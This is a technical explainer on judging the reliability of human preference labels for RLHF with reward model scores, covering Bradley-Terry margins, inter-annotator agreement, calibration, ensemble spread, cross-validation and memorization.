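# Measuring the reliability of human preference labels with reward model scores

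## Preference labels, reward models and what "reliable" can mean

A preference label records which of two AI responses a person preferred. Companies that build chat assistants collect large numbers of these labels and train on them, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They do this because much of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key, and people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

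People who compare the same two responses often disagree, and someone who sees the same pair again a few days later may choose differently. A developer with a hundred thousand labels would like to know which ones to trust. One way to check each label is to use the scores of a reward model, a model trained on preference labels to predict what people will choose. How useful this check is depends on what "reliable" means, and the word can mean several things.

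### How people label a comparison

In each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one of the responses. The literature calls the picked response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Anthropic's researchers described an early large collection in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowd workers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and continued with the one they found more helpful. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. They could also mark how strong their preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, weighted the rest equally and kept no ties. Many later studies of label quality use the resulting dataset, HH-RLHF.

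For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI instead had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking supplied a label for every pair in it, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. Newer datasets often also record how strongly annotators prefer one response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), annotators placed each pair on a six-step scale, from response 1 being much better to response 2 being much better. The scale had no option for a tie, to discourage noncommittal answers, so annotators could avoid choosing only by marking both responses invalid.

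### From labels to a reward model

A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers usually make one from an existing language model: they remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and put in a layer that produces the score. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If the two responses score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

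$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each label it tries to lower the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that A wins with probability 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the difference changes sign and the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, and a single score means little by itself. The label for B also changes the model more. The size of the loss's slope is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.73 if the label is B and 0.27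 if it is A. This is part of why wrong labels are a problem in training.

Suppose 100 people label this pair and 70 choose A. The loss is lowest when A's score is about 0.85 higher than B's, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7 that A is chosen. The result would be the same if 70 people firmly preferred A and 30 firmly preferred B, or if all 100 were wavering and leaned slightly towards A, so the scores can't be used to distinguish these cases.

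Developers then use the reward model to score new responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the labels. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how much more likely the assistant is to produce each response than the starting model was.

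### Three senses of "reliable"

A reliable label can mean one that the same person would give again, one that other people would also give, or one that matches what a careful or expert judge would decide. A label can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

The least we can ask of a reliable label is that the same person would give it again, and people don't do this very consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample was small, with only ten people and 29 comparisons in the "slightly better" group. Still, the participants were judging answers to their own questions, where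 one might expect fairly firm preferences.

An annotator who gives the same answers when asked again can still be measuring the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative". A repeat test would not reveal a problem, even if the people who wrote the question meant something else by "helpful".

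Agreement between people has a ceiling that has nothing to do with mistakes. If a fraction p of people prefer one response, two people picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

At p = 0.7 the agreement rate is 0.58, so two people will disagree 42% of the time even if both read everything carefully and reported their preference correctly. The rate would be the same if there were one right answer and each annotator independently missed it 30% of the time. So we can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether annotators have different tastes or are careless.

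Agreement between annotators also doesn't guarantee a match with expert judgment. Each of the 10,461 comparisons in the MultiPref dataset has labels from two crowd workers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowd label and the expert label differed on 23.6% of these (counting a tie as a label), and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a lower bound, since comparisons with agreement inside both groups are probably easier. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, so a label's match with expert judgment depends a good deal on which expert is used, and a mismatch doesn't by itself show that the crowd is wrong.

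### Published agreement rates

Two early measurements of agreement are cited constantly. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, which the paper itself calls poor. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites both figures as a reason to check labels with reward models. But the two figures measure different things. OpenAI compared labelers with their peers, while Anthropic compared workers with the people who had set the task, which is closer to the expert sense of reliability. Anthropic had also largely let its workers decide what "helpful" meant, whereas OpenAI screened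 its labelers and gave them detailed instructions. It isn't clear that the screening helped, since a second group of OpenAI labelers, hired without a screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time.

By the formula above, two labelers would agree 72.6% of the time if every comparison split people about 84 to 16 and nobody made a mistake. They would agree equally often if every comparison had a right answer and each labeler missed it 16% of the time.

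Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. With separate questions, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

More recent figures are mostly similar. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, relabel 720 comparisons from HH-RLHF. Two annotators labeled each comparison, and they gave the same answer 59% of the time, with "no preference" allowed. The annotators also rated each response separately, at another time, and the preferences implied by those ratings matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time, about as often as two annotators matched each other. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new annotators matched the original HH-RLHF labels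 59% of the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), whose annotators compared responses from AI agents that handle private information, has a higher figure of 78.1%.

Raw percentages like these are hard to compare, because some agreement comes from luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators answered at random while keeping their usual mix of answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common answers, chance agreement is 0.5, so OpenAI's 72.6% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.45.

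Correcting for chance can lower agreement drastically when one answer dominates. Annotators in *PrivacyAlign* also marked whether a response left out something it needed, and they agreed on this 75.8% of the time. But they marked only 16.5% of responses, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time, so the kappa is only 0.120. In a more extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199, which gives 99.5% agreement but a kappa of zero. This affects choices between two responses less, as long as each position wins about half the time.

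Some published kappas are much higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons with three to five annotators each, using a weighted kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They computed it after filtering. Similar filtering raised kappa in the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data, where the raw value was 0.489. The team kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and dropped the comparison if even those lay more than two points apart. For example, they would drop a comparison with labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) still span four points. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 once the team also removed comparisons whose average rounded to zero. A figure like 0.89 therefore describes agreement among the labels left after filtering, and it is weak evidence that annotators themselves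 agree more than they did in 2022.

It is unclear whether such filtering removes errors. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the unfiltered labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% and 24% of comparisons, respectively. They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In one pair, the responses took 356 and 53 words to answer whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The researchers judged the causes themselves and agreed only moderately, with kappas just under 0.6. Even so, the results cast doubt on the premise in *Secrets of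 RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that human choices are noisy readings of an underlying truth, which would make a dissenting label a defect to repair. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a large share of dissenting labels accurately reflect what an annotator wanted.

### Why researchers turn to reward scores

All of these agreement rates need at least two labels for the same comparison, and most preference data has only one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists one annotator per prompt for both HH-RLHF, which has 169,352 comparisons, and PRISM, a dataset built specifically to capture differences between people. Its own dataset is unusual in having at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, but the experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of them, picked at random, to imitate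 ordinary data collection. Single labels are probably the norm because a second label for every comparison would double the cost of labeling without adding any new prompts.

A reward model can score any response to any prompt, so it can provide an estimate for every comparison in a dataset, including those labeled only once. This requires only computing time. If the model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one, a researcher has some reason to recheck that label.

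When a reward model assigns a low probability to an annotator's choice, the annotator may have made a mistake or may have a real preference that most people don't share, or the reward model may be wrong. A reward model learns from many people's choices, so its probability is at best an estimate of what a typical annotator would pick. It is therefore closest to a measure of reliability in the sense of agreement between annotators. It doesn't directly measure whether this annotator would give the same answer again or whether an expert would endorse it.

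A common refinement of the Bradley-Terry model, described by Liu and colleagues, has the same problem. It multiplies the difference in scores by a number β for each annotator, which is meant to capture that annotator's reliability. With scores of 2 and 1, an annotator with β = 3 picks A about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks A half the time. But β only measures how closely an annotator's choices follow the shared ordering, so a careful annotator with consistent but unusual taste would also get a low β.

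## Scores that reward models give to a single comparison

A reward model gives each comparison two scores, one per response, and researchers combine them in several ways to judge a label. Most of these measures start from the margin, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

$$d = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

The margin $d$ is positive when the model ranks the two responses as the annotator did and negative when it reverses them. Wang and colleagues call this margin the preference strength. The logistic function converts it into the probability that the model gives to the annotator's label, $p = \sigma(d)$. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\log p$.

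Margin, probability and loss always put labels in the same order but space them differently. The probability hardly changes once the margin is above 4 or below −4, whereas the loss keeps growing by about one for each further point the margin falls below −4. A few labels that strongly disagree with the model's scores can therefore dominate an average of losses but have much less effect on an average of probabilities.

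Certainty leaves the label out. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, define it as

$$c = \left|P(A \succ B) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The score c is 0 when the model predicts an even split and approaches 0.5 when it predicts that everyone will choose the same response. If the annotator had picked the other response, the margin would change sign and p would become 1 − p, but c would stay the same. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a similar score for a model that reads both responses together and outputs a verdict, A or B. This score is the absolute value of the log of the ratio of the two verdicts' probabilities. In a Bradley-Terry model, it equals the absolute value of the margin.

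With M reward models there are M margins for each comparison. Wang and colleagues, who used ten models, take their mean and standard deviation:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} d_m \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(d_m - \hat\mu)^2}$$

Some researchers divide by M − 1 instead, which makes the standard deviation 22% larger with three models. A cruder measure is the share of models with a positive margin, meaning that their ranking matches the label.

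### Three models, three comparisons

Suppose three reward models score three comparisons. The table computes the probability, its negative logarithm and the certainty from the mean margin.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 2.0, 1.6, 2.4 | −0.3, 0.4, 0.2 | −3.0, −2.5, −3.5 |
| Mean margin | 2.0 | 0.1 | −3.0 |
| Probability of the label | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
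| Negative logarithm | 0.13 | 0.64 | 3.05 |
| Certainty | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of the margin | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Votes for the label | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The reward models' scores agree with the label in comparison 1 and disagree with it in comparison 3 on every measure of fit. In comparison 2, the vote suggests moderate support for the label, but it would drop to one in three if a single margin fell from 0.2 to just below zero. The probability of 0.52 is a better summary here because the scores give almost no reason to prefer either response.

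Comparison 3 has both the highest certainty and the most suspicious label. These are compatible because certainty measures how clear the comparison is to the model, and a clear comparison can have a wrong label. Certainty is useful before any labels exist, for instance to find questions with an obvious answer. Finding wrong labels requires the margin, the probability or the votes. When certainty is low, the model's scores provide little evidence about whether the label is right or wrong.

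Wang and colleagues give three real examples from HH-RLHF that resemble these. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the chosen response refused and the rejected one offered an address, and the mean margin was 9.16. When a user wanted help with an outdoor running routine, both responses only asked a question back, and the mean margin was 0.0027. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the mean margin was −5.86, and they class that label as incorrect.

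There is decent evidence that reward models predict human labels better when they are more certain. Liu, Cai and colleagues scored six preference datasets with one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. In most of the datasets, it matched more than 90% of the human labels on the tenth of comparisons where it was most certain. *CAMEL* also reports that accuracy rises steeply with its confidence score, although it measured this on comparisons from the model's own training data. Neither result shows how to interpret the remaining cases, where the model is certain but disagrees with the label.

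### Shift and scale

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model can add any constant to both scores, and a different constant for each prompt, because only the difference between the two scores matters. A response that scores 5 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 on another.

DPO depends on this freedom. The score that a DPO-trained assistant implies for a response includes a term that depends only on the prompt. This term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the margin, and researchers can compute every measure above from such an assistant without knowing the term's value.

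The constants distort comparisons of raw scores across models. Suppose that in comparison 1 the three models give the chosen response 2.0, 11.6 and −2.6, and the rejected response 0, 10 and −5. The margins are still 2.0, 1.6 and 2.4, with a standard deviation of 0.33. But the scores of the chosen response have a standard deviation of 5.9, which looks like large disagreement even though the models agree about the comparison. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook the problem. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem without retraining by measuring the spread of the margins.

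Multiplying all scores by a positive constant keeps the sign of every margin, so accuracy and votes stay the same, but it changes the probabilities. Doubling the margin in comparison 1 raises the probability of the label from 0.88 to 0.98, and doubling it in comparison 3 lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.002.

In principle the training loss fixes the scale, since for a 70–30 split among annotators the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85. But most comparisons have only one label, and for one label the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the size of the margins depends on how the developers train the model. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, trained 60 reward models on the same 99,926 pairs. For some of them they replaced the hard labels with softer targets, such as a probability of 0.9 (a margin of 2.2) instead of 1. With the ordinary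 Bradley-Terry loss, the softer targets reduced the average size of the margins on new comparisons to 82–90% of that with hard labels, while accuracy stayed within one percentage point. So two models can be equally good at picking the winner and still give different probabilities.

Differences in scale also distort averages over several models. Suppose the margins are 0.3, 0.4 and −4.0, and the third model's margins are typically ten times as large as the others'. The mean is −1.1, although two of the three margins match the label. Dividing the third margin by ten gives −0.4 and a mean of 0.1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes a similar correction by subtracting an offset from each model's scores and dividing by a scale factor, both estimated on separate data. Voting needs no such correction, but it counts a margin of −0.01 the same as a margin of −5.

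### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Among comparisons where the model gives response A a probability of 0.8, annotators should choose A about 80% of the time. The simplest way to get closer to this is to divide every margin by the same number T, called the temperature:

$$p = \sigma(d/T)$$

Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out labels, which the model did not train on. Suppose that in 100 held-out comparisons the model's two scores always differ by 2, and that 73 of the labels agree with the model. With T = 1 the model predicts 88% agreement, and the average loss is 0.67. With T = 2 it predicts 73%, which is correct, and the loss falls to 0.58. With T = 4 it predicts 62%, and the loss rises to 0.61. The best temperature is therefore 2. Real margins vary in size, so researchers fit a single T to all of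 them at once.

At this temperature, the probabilities in the worked example become 0.73, 0.51 and 0.18. The order of the comparisons and all the votes stay the same. But a rule that flags every label with a probability below 0.1 would flag comparison 3 before calibration and not after, so a fixed cutoff means little unless the model has been calibrated.

The temperature should also be tested on labels that were not used to fit it. *WildReward* (2026) fits two numbers instead of one, σ(a × d + b), on half of a benchmark and reports an average gap of less than 3% between confidence and accuracy on the other half. A drawback of the extra number b is that the two responses' preference probabilities can add up to more than 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a margin of 2 gives one response a probability of 0.92, and the reversed margin of −2 gives the other 0.18.

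Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use histogram binning, a more flexible method. They sort half of a dataset by predicted probability and divide it into 30 bins of equal size. Then they replace every prediction in a bin with the share of comparisons in that bin where the first response won. This can correct errors that no single temperature can, such as predictions that are too extreme at high probabilities but about right near the middle. It also needs more data. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of their datasets, has about 83,000 entries, so half of it provides about 1,400 per bin, which gives each bin's share a sampling error of up to about 1.3 percentage points.

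#### How to read a calibration curve

For each bin of comparisons, a calibration curve shows the average predicted probability that a response wins on the horizontal axis and how often annotators chose that response on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is too flat. For example, responses with a predicted probability of 0.9 might win only 75% of the time, and those with 0.1 might win 25% of the time. An underconfident model's curve is S-shaped and steeper than the diagonal in the middle.

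The plot has to include each comparison in both orders, as A against B and as B against A. *RewardUQ* explains that both are needed because the order is arbitrary and reversing it reverses the outcome. If the chosen response always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin and the curve would be useless.

The usual summary of the curve is the expected calibration error, the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

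$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\right|$$

If half the comparisons are in a bin with a gap of 0.02 and half are in a bin with a gap of 0.15, the error is 0.085. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 0.1 for two model sizes on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The smaller model made more predictions close to 0.5 and was slightly overconfident when it did favor one response.

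A model can have a small calibration error and still be useless for finding suspect labels. A model that predicted 0.5 for every comparison would have an error of zero, since each comparison counts once in each order, but it couldn't identify any suspect labels. Because the error is an average, it can also hide differences between kinds of prompts. If a model's predictions of 0.9 come true 98% of the time for programming questions and 82% of the time for jokes, and both are equally common, the calibration curve will look perfect at 0.9. Fitting one temperature to the whole dataset can't correct this, so the model will be overconfident when it disagrees with labels on jokes.

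Calibration also takes the held-out labels as they are, mistakes included. Suppose 98% of careful people would choose A, but annotators record the wrong response 10% of the time by accident. The share of labels for A will then be

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.884$$

and a well-calibrated model will predict about 0.88. Its output estimates what annotators of this kind would record, which is not quite the same as what they would want on reflection. If a label has a calibrated probability of 0.05, about one annotator in twenty would be expected to give it, and some of those would mean it.

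### Whether the model trained on the label

The margin is hardest to interpret when the model was trained on the label being checked. Training pushes up the margin of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Suppose a model would have given a mistaken label a margin of −0.5, but training on that label raises it to 0.3. The label now passes a check for a positive margin because the model was trained on it.

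Such in-sample scores are still informative, because a model can't always fit a label that conflicts with many similar ones. Wang and colleagues trained their ten models on HH-RLHF and then scored the same labels. The mean margin was negative for about 25% of them, so the models had clearly not memorized their data. Training pushes these margins up, so a negative margin after training is, if anything, stronger evidence of a conflict than the same margin on an unseen label, and a positive margin is weaker evidence that the label is fine.

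Researchers can avoid this with cross-validation. They divide the dataset into, say, five parts (called folds), train a model on four and score the fifth, then repeat this for each of the other folds, so that every label is scored by a model that wasn't trained on it. This takes five training runs, each with a fifth less data. Lin and colleagues use out-of-fold probabilities of this kind as one input to their soft targets.

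When labelers rank several responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's did, the resulting comparisons overlap. Training a model on "A beats B" and "B beats C" practically gives it the label for A against C. Researchers should therefore put all comparisons that share a prompt in the same fold. Lin and colleagues apply this rule to their evaluation data, which shares no prompts with the training data.

Cross-validation keeps a label from influencing its own score, but the folds still share annotators and instructions. If most annotators favored long answers without reading them closely, a model trained on four folds will score long answers higher in the fifth. It will give high margins to the careless labels, and may give a negative margin to the label of a careful annotator who noticed that the shorter answer was right.

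A reward model trained on other data doesn't learn the labeling patterns of the dataset it scores, but it does learn those of its own training data. The people who labeled that training data may have had different instructions. If they put safety first, the model's scores will conflict with many sound labels from annotators who had to judge helpfulness alone. A negative margin from an outside model can therefore reflect a difference between two labeling projects, which would not arise in cross-validation within one project.

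It can also be hard to establish that a reward model wasn't trained on the comparisons it scores, because developers of public reward models often draw on the same public datasets. For its calibration, *How Humans Help LLMs* scored the Skywork preference dataset with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which Skywork had trained on that dataset. The paper fitted the calibration bins on one half of the dataset and tested them on the other, but the model had been trained on both halves. After calibration, most Skywork comparisons looked clear-cut, while most in PKU-SafeRLHF looked close to even. The Skywork comparisons may well be clearer, but some of the difference could come from the model's training on their labels.

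### What the spread between models means

The standard deviation of the margin is a poor measure of doubt about the label. In the worked example, it is smallest in comparison 2 (0.29), where the models differ on which response scores higher, and largest in comparison 3 (0.41), where the same response scores higher on every model. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across HH-RLHF. When they sorted the dataset by mean margin, the standard deviation was low in the middle and higher at both ends. In their three printed examples, it was 0.99 for the singer's address, 0.22 for the running routine and 0.75 for the study advice.

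Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to disagree on strong preferences and on serious labeling errors. Differences in scale could produce a similar pattern. If one model's margins are all 20% larger than another's, the two differ by 0.02 when the smaller margin is 0.1 and by 1.8 when it is 9. Converting each margin to a probability before taking the standard deviation largely removes this effect. In the worked example, the standard deviations become 0.03, 0.07 and 0.02, so comparison 2 now has the largest.

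Even then, the spread captures only one kind of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* distinguishes uncertainty about the right scores, which more data could reduce, from the randomness of the labels themselves, which would remain even if the scores were perfect. If model m gives the label the probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\text{average of } p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{randomness of labels}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_m}_{\text{spread between models}}$$

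In comparison 2 the spread contributes only about 2% of the total, because the models all predict a roughly even split among annotators. Four models with margins of 4, 4, −4 and −4 would have a mean margin of 0 and an average probability of 0.5, almost the same as in comparison 2, but the spread would contribute 93%. Each of these models predicts a clear winner, but two favor one response and two favor the other. Another model or annotator could resolve this conflict, whereas more labels for comparison 2 would probably just confirm the even split. The formula also counts firm differences of taste as randomness.

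A small spread in the models' scores is reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab write each model's error as a part that all the models share plus a part of its own. Averaging over more models shrinks the individual parts but not the shared part, and disagreement between the models reflects only the individual parts. If every model adds one point to the longer response, the scores are the same as they would be if the models were unbiased and the longer response really were one point better. No calculation on the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, which is the core of Afrin and Shihab's proof that a shared error can't be detected from inside the group.

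They also give a formula for how many independent models a group is worth. With J models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above 2.

Reward models with a common origin share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary test data, all 25 had nearly the same accuracy. But models from the same pretraining run agreed with each other more, and overrated the responses that another model from that run had scored highest. Even models from different runs made some of the same mistakes. In one example, the whole ensemble gave a good score to a long-winded reply that didn't answer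 the user. Ten models trained on one dataset in different orders, like those of Wang and colleagues, probably have even more in common, since they also learn from the same labels. If those labels favor a confident tone, all ten models can score the wrong response higher, as a bad label does, with very little spread in their scores.

Picking models from different developers helps less than one might hope, although the evidence comes from other tasks. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. Their results correlated at 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, and by a somewhat different calculation the 17 were worth fewer than three independent voters. Some of this correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong.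 Almost every pair gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and the most accurate models were especially alike. In a small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

To find an error that a group of models shares, researchers need information from outside the group, such as new human labels. A single stronger model is a poor substitute. Afrin and Shihab show that if researchers treat its judgments as the truth, its random errors look exactly like an error that all the other models share. They recommend two reference points that fail for unrelated reasons, such as an exact automatic check and a separate model. Most preference labels have no exact check, so at least one reference point will usually have to be a human judge.

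## Ten reward models trained on the labels they then judge

Wang and colleagues published the first full method for checking preference labels with reward scores in January 2024. They trained ten reward models on the preference labels in HH-RLHF, then used the models' scores to sort those same labels into correct, ambiguous and incorrect. A conference version published that November, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), added a second dataset and further tests.

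All ten models started from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The team set aside 10% of the roughly 170,000 comparisons for validation and trained every model on the rest, shuffled differently for each model. Each comparison's preference strength is the mean of its ten margins. *Clean First, Align Later*, a 2025 benchmark of cleaning methods, calls a similar average over eight models the "reward gap". The method needs ten training runs once per dataset, and the team suggests training small sets of add-on weights instead of whole models to reduce the computation.

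Preference strength was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons in HH-RLHF and about 15% of those in OpenAI's dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. Wang and colleagues take the lower share as a sign of cleaner labels. The spread of the ten margins was U-shaped in both datasets. They suggest that models don't fully learn wrong labels, because normal labels outnumber them, and that models may learn simple, unreliable patterns from very clear comparisons.

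### Why a model can contradict its own training labels

A reward model can't fit every label when similar comparisons have conflicting ones. Suppose that a share p of annotators really prefer response A, and that each annotator has a chance e of recording the opposite of what they prefer. The share of labels for A is then

$$(1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half shows what the flips do to the majority:

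$$e + (1-2e)\,p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as e is below one half, flips pull the observed preference toward an even split but don't reverse it. With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, A gets 74% of the labels. The best-fitting margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05 but still favors A.

Of 100 labels on comparisons of this kind, an average of 26 are for B, each with a margin of about −1.05. Eighteen of these come from people who preferred A but recorded the wrong response, and eight from people who preferred B. Another two mistakes go undetected because the annotators preferred B but recorded A. A negative margin therefore does point to mistakes here, but about three in ten of the labels with negative margins are correct. If annotators instead split 70–30 and make mistakes at the same rate, 38 labels are for B and only 14 of those are mistakes.

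More models of the same kind would not remove this limit. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same formula and ask how well anyone could tell a flipped label from a valid one with a single label per comparison. Suppose that both are equally likely beforehand. Even someone who knew the true margin d would be wrong with probability at least

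$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

The chance that a label goes against the majority preference is 10% for a true 90–10 split and 30% for a 70–30 split. To identify every flip in a dataset of n labels, the true margins would have to be around the natural log of n, or about 12 for the HH-RLHF training set. The clearest example that Wang and colleagues print, the request for a singer's address, has a margin of 9.16.

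Experiments that flip labels artificially fit the first part of this account, that random mistakes rarely reverse what a model learns. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, trained language models to recognize statements that express a given trait, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. When the model's internal representations separated the two kinds of statement well, accuracy held up until the flip rate was fairly high, but it fell sooner when the separation was poorer. Their theory predicts accuracy no better than chance when half the labels are flipped.

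Mistakes that cluster on one kind of comparison are much more harmful. Suppose that on technical questions the worse response often sounds more confident, and 60% of annotators record the opposite of what they would prefer after a close reading (e = 0.6). If 90% would prefer the better response, A (p = 0.9), then A gets only 42 of every 100 labels, and the best-fitting margin is 0.32 in favor of B. The suspect labels are now the 42 for A, but 36 of them are from people who preferred A and recorded it correctly, so flipping these labels would make the dataset worse.

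*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that where wrong labels are very likely, they dominate the training signal, and the model fits them instead of the true preference. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but annotators probably make more mistakes on some kinds of comparison than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) allows for this by letting the probability of a flipped label depend on the content of the comparison and the relation between the two responses. Wang and colleagues also found traditional methods for noisy labels unsuitable because they usually ignore the content. However, preference strength can only expose mistakes that are a minority among similar comparisons.

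### Memorization hides wrong labels

The calculation above assumes that a model can't learn each comparison separately. A large model can do this if it is trained on the same data enough times, and it can then fit a wrong label without changing how it scores similar comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on training and validation labels rose together during the first pass through the data. On later passes, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or fell. Eventually, nearly all predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

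Cohere, a Canadian AI company, saw the same problem. *Command A* (2025) reports that the company's reward models memorized their training data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass, so Cohere used each set of comparisons only once.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization directly. They trained 25 reward models on different parts of PRISM and another 25 on different parts of Community Alignment, a dataset in which people pick the best of four responses. For each comparison, 20 models had its label in their training data and 5 did not. To measure how much the models memorized a label, they subtracted the average probability the 5 models gave it from the average the 20 gave it. Validation accuracy was best after one pass through the training data, but they deliberately trained for three, by which point the models had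 memorized most comparisons.

So a longer training run would have produced fewer negative margins from the same labels. An untrained reward model's scores would contradict about half the labels, and those of a model that had memorized every label would contradict none. The 25% found in HH-RLHF therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the labels, but other researchers cite it as an error rate. Im and Li, for instance, cite this work when they write that HH-RLHF contains about 25–30% inherent noise.

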